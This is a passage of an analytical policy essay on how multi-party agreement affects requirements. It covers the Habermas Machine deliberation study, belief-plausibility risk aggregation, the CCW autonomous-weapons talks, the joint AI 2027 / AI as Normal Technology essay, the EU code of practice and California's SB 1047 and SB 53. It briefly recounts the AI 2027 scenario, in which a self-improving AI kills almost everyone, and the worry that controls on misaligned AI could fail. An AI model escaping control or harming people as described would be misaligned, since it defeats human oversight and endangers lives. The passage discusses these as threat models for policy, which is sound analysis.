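A merging procedure doesn't always work against the minority. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system of language models called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, 2024). Groups of about five each considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members wrote their opinions privately, and the machine combined them into statements it predicted the group would endorse. The members ranked these statements and criticised the winner, and the machine wrote revised versions for another vote.

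The machine chooses its drafts by simulating an election. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), it writes 16 candidates, predicts how each member would rank them and keeps the winner. It repeats this until it has four winners for the real members to rank.

Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time in a comparison with 75 human mediators, who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. They also preferred the revised statements to the first ones in about two thirds of cases. On average, the net majority within a group grew by about eight percentage points over the whole process, but it did not grow when people only read one another's opinions.

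Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence by comparing the position of each group statement with the positions of the members' opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, more than the minority's share of the group. People's own opinions, however, shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

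This is encouraging for keeping critics' objections in a merged text, but the study didn't measure how strong the statements were. A sentence acknowledging that some people worry about safety could presumably raise the minority's weight without requiring anyone to act. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', so the statements probably weren't vaguer than an ordinary compromise, though they might still have been weaker than what some participants first asked for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not treat consensus as its goal.

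The rule for counting preferences also affects the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, describes an earlier version of the system that could either weigh everyone equally or consider only the unhappiest member. Suppose four people rate a precise clause 6 out of 7 and a fifth rates it 1, while all five rate a vague clause 4. The precise clause has the higher average (5 against 4), but the vague one wins if only the unhappiest person counts (4 against 1). Protecting a minority can therefore weaken or strengthen a requirement, depending on what the minority wants.

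### Reporting belief and plausibility separately

Camps also have to merge their risk estimates, and an average can hide their disagreement, as it can on a Delphi panel. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends reporting two numbers alongside a probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

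In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too, so the gap between the two numbers comes from not knowing what is on those sides.

To use this for a hazard, each person divides 100% between evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Suppose a critic answers 60%, 10% and 30%, and an advocate answers 10%, 60% and 30%. One way to combine them, Yager's rule, multiplies each part of one answer by each part of the other:

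- At least one person has evidence for the hazard and the other doesn't contradict it: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.27.
- At least one has evidence against it and the other doesn't contradict it: also 0.27.
- Neither knows: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- They contradict each other: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37.

Belief is 27%. Plausibility is 100% minus the 27% evidence against, or 73%. If we leave out what each person doesn't know, the critic's probability is 86% and the advocate's is 14%, which average 50%. Two people with almost no evidence either way could also average 50%.

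Yager's rule counts contradiction as ignorance, so belief and plausibility alone still don't show whether people disagree about the evidence or lack it. If both people answered 10%, 10% and 80%, belief would be 17% and plausibility 83%, but the contradiction would be only 2%, compared with 37% in the first case. Publishing the contradiction as well would distinguish the two cases. Dempster's rule instead removes the contradiction and scales up the rest. In the first case it gives a belief of 43% and a plausibility of 57%, which makes the camps look much closer to agreement than they are.

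Lohn applies the idea to the sceptics, who estimated the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and the concerned participants, who estimated it at 25%. Both groups could have the same belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group had hardly any evidence either way. They would then disagree about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim the groups meant this, since nobody asked them. Analysts could find out by asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it.

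The answers would still be guesses, and experts have less practice at giving them than at giving probabilities. Lohn also warns that the rules for combining them can produce strange results. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and otherwise certain that there won't be one, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of only 4.2%, because it treats their opinions as independent evidence against a catastrophe. Assuming independence makes no sense if the experts have read the same papers, and Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging in such cases.

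Each camp could also quote only the figure that suits it, advocates the 27% and critics the 73%, so a list of requirements should include both figures next to the hazard, along with the 37%.

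## Autonomous weapons requirements negotiated under a veto

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), concluded in 1980, restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. It has 128 member states and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if one member formally objects. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, when no treaty dealt specifically with them. The talks are therefore a real case in which every new requirement needs unanimous consent and the list of requirements started almost empty.

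After three years of informal meetings, members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the name, any member state can take part, and delegates mostly state their governments' positions. In 2023 members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

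The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text", a draft he revised as states commented. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, begins by warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and still demand its deletion at the end of the negotiations.

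### What states and campaigners want

Campaigners want a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force. Many, including the coalition Stop Killer Robots, also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules too. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

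The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules and argue that existing law is sufficient (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States prefers guidelines. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form the control takes (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

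Britain, France and Germany took a middle position. A Human Rights Watch campaigner told Reuters that the three countries had proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

The dispute in these talks is about what human control means in practice and who gets to check for it, but hardly anyone argues against human control as such.

Some requirements were weakened before any state had to veto them. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people was missing from the July 2026 draft, yet the ICRC called that draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. The British campaign group Article 36 considers the same ban critical, but its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* judged that states were unlikely to add it soon. A camp that expects to lose may settle for less at the start, and comparing drafts won't reveal this.

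### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Many states favour a "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The December 2025 draft prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or are impossible to use lawfully for some other reason. It also bars forces from using a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires.

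For all other autonomous weapons, the draft says states should carry out legal reviews, test the weapons in realistic simulations and train the people who use them. States should also limit where and how long a weapon operates and make sure someone can deactivate it in time.

The prohibitions add little, because the law of war already forbids unlawful weapons. The state that wants a weapon usually makes the legal judgement of whether it "cannot be used in compliance" with the law, and a state that considers its own weapon lawful would give up nothing. The ICRC's proposals would add much more, since an inspector could check whether any of a weapon's target profiles represents a person.

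The regulations cover more hazards but don't demand much. Most of them say "should", and none sets a maximum area or duration.

### Trying the draft on particular cases

Scenarios are a good way to find out what such general wording would require. During the final session, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held four workshops in which delegates applied the law to realistic military operations, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. An analyst can also use scenarios to find requirements, by changing one detail at a time and noting when the answer changes.

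Suppose a warship uses an autonomous system to shoot down incoming missiles. The missiles arrive within seconds, so nobody has time to approve each shot, and requiring approval would effectively ban the system. On the open sea, it might be enough to limit the system to missiles and give the captain an off switch. Near an airport, the system also needs a reliable way to exclude airliners, or the captain must switch it off when airliners are close. If the targets are people on a beach, some may try to surrender, and limiting where or how long the system operates would not protect them.

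The scenario also supports advocates' complaint that rules written around the dangers can neglect the possible benefits. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could significantly reduce harm. The December draft has no clause on these benefits. If a weapon would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers or missiles it replaces, keeping it out of service could lead to more civilian deaths. Drafters could require a state that claims this benefit to demonstrate it in trials, as with an advocate's other promises.

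The draft also depends on optimistic assumptions about AI. It calls for commanders to anticipate a weapon's effects, with testing to show them what the weapon can and cannot do. But a system trained to recognise tanks from images may pass every test and still mistake a snow-covered tractor for a tank if nobody thought to test it on one. Weapons running the same software would probably all make that mistake.

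A cap on the number of attacks would limit the damage even from a failure nobody had foreseen. Suppose a weapon wrongly identifies 2% of the targets it attacks. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.1 if it may attack five times before a person has to authorise it again, and 10 if it may attack 500 times. Limits on area and time help less when the area contains many objects the weapon could misidentify, such as tractors.

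An off switch helps only if somebody notices the error, so the draft also asks states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. It doesn't specify how a state would show that it had succeeded.

### The human control clause from 2024 to 2026

The clause on human judgement and control went through many versions, and the changes did not all weaken it.

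| Version | Main content | What had gone |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | "Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | |
| November 2024 | "Control" in place of "involvement"; a ban on systems that operate without it | |
| 18 December 2025 | Human judgement and control "is needed"; five measures for achieving it | The explicit ban; a requirement for predictable and explainable effects |
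| 7 July 2026 | Predictability and explainability restored in another paragraph | The restriction to military targets by nature |
| Chair's suggestions, final session | "Control and human judgment", exercised "directly or indirectly" | The limit on the number of attacks |
| 3 September 2026 | A fuller explanation of predictability and related terms | A related paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons |
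| Final report, September 2026 | Control and human judgement still required | Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability, ethics, design and development |

Article 36 (2024) wanted the text to rule out any weapon without meaningful human control, or without "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", the draft's phrase at the time. Britain preferred the word "involvement", which is vague, since a person who presses a start button is involved. In an undated United Nations transcript, another delegation agrees with Britain but accepts "control and judgment" instead. The clause had become considerably stronger by 8 November 2024, when, according to Digital Watch, the draft prohibited systems that operated without context-appropriate control.

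**December 2025.** The chair moved the clause from the section on general legal principles to the one on prohibitions and regulations, as Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports. States "should" ensure control through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
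- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects"

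In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the draft no longer made clear that a lack of human control warranted a prohibition. It also wanted the chair to restore an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. In den Bosch later explained that some delegations didn't regard these words as agreed legal terms with a shared meaning.

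In July 2026, the draft report restored the four terms in a separate paragraph. But the chair had removed the restriction to targets that are military by nature, which would have protected the bus. The ICRC complained about the removal and traced the restriction back to the "military objects" measure in December.

States met for the final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish the report. In den Bosch suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", and dropping the limit on the number of attacks. Delegates argued about the new word order, and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows why.

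Israel had objected to the old phrase because it might suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It wanted the text to recognise that people can also exercise judgement beforehand, when they design a system or plan a mission. Britain and Japan also supported the new word order. Norway called it "a major concession", and Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could include a machine controlling itself.

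Another proposed sentence would have let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that an attack would be lawful. Pakistan pointed out that a state could satisfy this rule by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if nobody could then constrain the weapon. Israel thought the sentence demanded too much because it might require a human decision for each use.

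Ireland proposed that people should also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway read the proposal differently. It said that nobody had to control the system constantly, but that if the law required a judgement at some point, a person had to be able to act on it then. Norway's answer seems reasonable, and it would still allow the warship's missile defence if the captain could switch it off before an airliner came within range.

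States also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Canada, which accepted the chair's version, said the measures were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that such language would turn essential safeguards into options, and the ICRC argued that the measures were already a minimum. Nigeria, Norway and others asked to restore the limit on the number of attacks. Norway acknowledged that "scale of operation" covered it, but wanted something more concrete.

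In den Bosch removed a neighbouring paragraph on 3 September. The December version had said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Neither word was acceptable to everyone, so he dropped the paragraph, although nobody in the exchange defended making unlawful weapons. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called what remained a minimum and warned that any further "deletion or dilution" could endanger the whole package.

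More cuts followed before states adopted the final report that weekend. Human Rights Watch (2026) blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final report dropped the four terms about predictability and the references to ethics and to design and development, but it still stated that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

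Human Rights Watch adds that the report narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of war. In den Bosch described the adopted report's human control requirement slightly differently, as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had interpreted similar wording from the United States to include any human rights law that applies in wartime. The ICRC worries that police forces might use these weapons outside any war, where neither version would apply.

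Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". A veto is most powerful at that stage, because other states must choose between a weaker report and no report after three years of work. But the change from "involvement" to "control" strengthened the clause, and the predictability terms returned once before they were dropped for good, so the clause did not weaken steadily.

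### The November conference

CCW members met again from 16 to 21 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the report. The conference president proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed in closed meetings.

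| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
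| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The agreed task, as Løvold quotes it, is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any state can still block the binding option.

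Russia's stated reasons were that existing law governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Delegates in the corridors also said that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States wanted voluntary norms before any treaty.

Stop Killer Robots criticised the result as a diluted mandate, and the ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible.

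Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is mostly right, but the United States had asked for five years and a definitely non-binding result. It got two years, and whether the result will be binding is still undecided. The group's task has also moved from drafting "elements" to drafting an instrument. Treaty supporters gave up much more. They lost the word "negotiate", the commitment to a protocol and any promise of prohibitions.

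### Would a vote have produced stronger rules?

By early September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them were CCW members, or 55% of the membership, which was enough for a simple majority but well short of the 86 needed for two thirds. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Being open to negotiations is a weaker position than supporting them, so a two-thirds vote might not have passed.

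A vote would very likely have produced a stronger mandate, though nobody knows what the resulting treaty would have contained. States may have supported bold proposals because they expected another state to block them.

The UN General Assembly can act by majority. In December 2024 it adopted Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, with Russia voting against. Its resolutions don't bind states, but it can launch treaty negotiations or adopt a treaty for states to sign. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. The vote got around the veto, but the text kept any concessions that negotiators had made while the veto still applied.

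Willing states can also negotiate outside the forum. In 1996 CCW members tightened their protocol on landmines without banning anti-personnel mines. Negotiations outside the CCW produced a complete ban the following year, a precedent that CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* also cites. Cluster munitions allow an even closer comparison. After CCW members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban in 2006, Norway started separate talks that led to a treaty banning the weapons in 2008. CCW members kept talking, and by 2011 they had a draft protocol that would have banned outright only cluster munitions made before 1980. Dozens of states rejected it, partly because they feared it would make newer ones look acceptable.

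In both cases the willing states wrote the stricter text, which is good evidence for the dilution claim. The main objection to this route is that other states can stay out. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban, but all three accepted the weaker 1996 rules on landmines. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly bind few of the states that build most of them.

Whether the strict treaty would still prevent more harm depends on what share of weapons it covers. Suppose every autonomous weapon causes the same harm. The strict treaty prevents 90% of the harm from its members' weapons, while a weak agreement covers all weapons but prevents only 10% of the harm. If the strict treaty's members own 20% of all autonomous weapons, it would prevent 18% of the total harm, which is more than the weak agreement would. If they own only 5%, it would prevent just 4.5%, which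 is less.

A treaty can influence states that never join it. The United States stayed outside the landmine ban, but in 2014 and 2022 it adopted policies that limited its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. That influence has limits, since the United States agreed in 2024 to send such mines to Ukraine. Members can also leave a treaty, and a Reuters report in ThePrint mentions recent European withdrawals from the landmine ban over threats from Russia. If a major war can push states to take back a weapon they had given up, a ban on weapons that many generals see as essential would face even more pressure.

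The objection about missing military powers is a weaker defence of the veto than it sounds, because CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate a binding protocol and then refused to join it. By blocking the mandate, they kept other states from using the CCW to write binding rules for themselves.

States can negotiate in more than one forum. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises the assumption that they must have either a treaty or nothing. The expert group could spend the next two years on rules for testing and training that the military powers might accept, while other states negotiate the ICRC's ban on targeting people in another forum. Russia has already said that discussing these weapons in other forums is counterproductive, and some governments may not want to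 pay for two sets of talks. But states have had both weak and strict rules on landmines for almost 30 years, and a state that accepts the weak rules can still join the ban.

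## Frontier AI in joint essays and negotiated rules

The CCW's rules require its members to agree on every word. In 2025, six people who write about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) chose to work the same way. Asterisk published their joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November. It lists 11 points that all six accept.

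Three of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had led the work on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future. Lifland summarises the plot in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI comes close to automating a leading company's programming in early 2027, then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it far surpasses the best humans at every mental task. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and humanity survives, partly through luck. Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending that needed less luck, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

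Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after the scenario. They expect AI to change society greatly but gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The sixth writer, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, brought the group together.

The two sides are only roughly critics and advocates. The *AI 2027* team wants to slow development. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that limit who may have the technology, but they also don't want companies to push it into everything as fast as possible.

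### Writing by unanimous consent

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that CSET held in July 2025. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who then rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

The first five points are forecasts. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do almost everything top humans can do, but faster and cheaper. If strong AGI arrived within a decade, life would not be normal. AI will soon match experts on most existing tests, may still fail in 2029 at chores such as booking a flight, and will matter at least as much as the internet.

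The other six are mostly about policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not control critical systems or make important decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and face independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
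- Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
- Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The essay omits several of the most disputed proposals, including a pause in development, licences to train large models, and limits on publishing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). This is unsurprising, since any one of six people could block a sentence.

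The writers recorded some disagreements within the points they accepted. On alignment, Kapoor and Narayanan think other ways of controlling AI will help. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes much more capable than people.

### Two of the points as requirements

None of the policy points is precise enough for an inspector to check. The point about audits might become:

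*A company that trains a model using more than ___ operations must let an auditor approved by ___ test it every ___ days during training and again at the end, and must not release it until ___.*

The point about self-improvement might become:

*A company must tell ___ within ___ days once its AI systems make its own research at least ___ times as fast as its staff could manage without them.*

| Missing detail | Outside audits | Secret self-improvement |
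|---|---|---|
| Who | Which developers the rule covers, and who approves and pays the auditor | Which public body receives the report |
| When | "Regularly" | "Quickly" |
| Threshold | What counts as failing | How much faster counts as rapid |
| Consequence | Whether a failure stops training, release or neither | What the public body may do about it |

The two sides would probably fill in some of these blanks differently. In *AI 2027* the danger starts inside the company, so a failed audit ought to stop training. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, so they might want a failed audit only to delay release.

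In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, so a self-improvement threshold of 1.5 would alert the government about a year before programming is close to fully automated. The jump from automated programming to superintelligence then takes about a year, so if companies reported only annually, the government might receive a single report, possibly after the jump was over.

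Measuring the speed-up would be hard, since no company is going to stop using AI just to provide a comparison. A regulator could more easily check when a company first used a new model in its own research.

The ban on AI control of critical systems applies to "current AIs". The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that handing over important decisions might make sense later, once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. The essay doesn't settle what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

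### Whether a middle position makes sense

Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who mixes the two views risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Each view depends on its own account of cause and effect. In their view, the main limits on AI's power come from outside the system, from regulation, slow institutions and the need to learn from the real world, and better design can't remove them. In the other view, AI that automates its own research soon overcomes such limits. Anyone who combines explosive progress with slow institutions has to explain why the limits hold in some places and not others.

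Suppose one view implies that AI will transform the world by 2032 and the other by 2082. The midpoint is 2057, but neither view gives any reason to expect the transformation then. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

They also found that the two sides disagree about which questions divide them. Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, treats self-improvement as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they don't think it would remove the outside limits. Even after reading Alexander's comments several times on whether AI could greatly outdo people at forecasting and persuasion, they couldn't work out where they agreed with him.

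The *AI 2027* team had already replied to *AI as Normal Technology* that summer, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes the premise that institutions will hold AI back, though it came too early to answer the warning about a middle ground. The team argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, while doctors had simply started using chatbots. The team also thinks AI companies will be the first to use AI heavily in their own work, with little regulation to stop them.

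The two sides disagree even about how much people use AI today. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions and samples presumably differed. A requirement that developers publish how often people use their models, and for what, would help with this dispute whichever side is right.

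The warning about incoherence is convincing for forecasts but much less so for lists of requirements, because a person can want whistleblower protection without any theory of how fast AI will improve. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs. The AI Futures Project calls them "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", noting that both sides want transparency, incident reports and international cooperation.

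But some requirements conflict. In their original article, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that limiting who may have powerful AI would concentrate the market and leave society less able to adapt. Open release would help with ordinary risks, they argued, but might release an uncontrollable system. The AI Futures Project calls this a straw man because the project would restrict large companies first and expects them to reach dangerous capabilities well before open models do. If open models later became just as capable, drafters would still have to decide whether to apply the same limits to them.

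### A shared forecast that failed

All six writers expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Results in mathematics contradicted that forecast more than two years before that date. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, in July 2026 and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. A machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, also describes a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

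The forecast's defenders could point to the word "independently". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But a doctoral student who proves a theorem that a supervisor suggested has still discovered something.

According to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the public record by August showed clear changes in the pace of mathematical discovery and of finding software vulnerabilities, but no appreciable acceleration in optimising algorithms. Optimising algorithms probably matters more for AI self-improvement than the other two. The new mathematical proofs don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects will be gradual. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, because the thesis is about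 how fast society changes.

Agreement between opponents is weaker evidence when they have all read the same things. A joint statement also doesn't show how sure each person is. The *AI 2027* team, for example, agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

If legislators had relied on the essay's forecast and delayed rules for AI-led research until 2029, the rules would have come too late to cover the 2026 proofs. A conditional requirement would not have depended on the forecast.

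### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary. Following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that refuse must satisfy the regulator by other means.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting in September 2024, including AI developers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late. No participant had a formal veto, but the developers had something like a collective one, because a code that no major developer signed would have been close to useless. The developers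 also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained of privileged access.

The clause on which risks a developer must assess changed in nearly every draft. Large-scale discrimination is a good example:

| Version | Status of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks |
| December 2024 | On the main list, but only if illegal |
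| March 2025 | On a second list, of risks that developers might consider |
| July 2025 | Off the compulsory list, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |

Four risks stayed compulsory: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

The chairs presented the March draft as more streamlined. Civil rights campaigners objected that it had made their main concern optional, and some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act agreed. The Act's wording partly supports the narrower list, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models, and discrimination isn't specific to them, since a small, old recruitment program can also discriminate. Companies mostly complained that the code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign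 it, arguing that it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

This change weakened the requirements by narrowing their scope, and the final version only partly reversed it. A developer must now consider discrimination, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The campaigners had wanted developers to do a full assessment every time.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Signing is still voluntary in late 2026, but the Act's underlying duties are legally binding. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

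### California's two bills

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI by state senator Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. He then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill.

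Their report, finished in June 2025, favoured transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | Nothing |
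| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Nothing |
| Safety plan | Developers write, follow and publish one | Large developers do the same |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection | Protection |
| Models used only inside a company | No regular reports on their risks | Large developers send the state summaries of catastrophic risks |
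| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation |

The maximum fine for a first violation involving a model trained with $100 million of computing fell from $10 million to $1 million. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote, even though the experts had favoured outside evaluation.

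Wiener presented SB 53 as a different kind of law from SB 1047, about transparency rather than liability. Many supporters of SB 1047 backed SB 53 as a first step, and Anthropic endorsed it. Opponents in the technology industry still objected, mainly because they thought individual states should not regulate how companies develop AI.

SB 53 is clearly weaker than SB 1047. It drops clauses, gives companies longer to report most incidents, and sets lower fines. But SB 1047 never became law, and SB 53 added requirements to the rules California had in 2024, including new reports on models used inside companies. Those reports also come closer than anything in SB 1047 to covering what the joint essay recommended that governments watch for.

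### A judgment that both camps could sign

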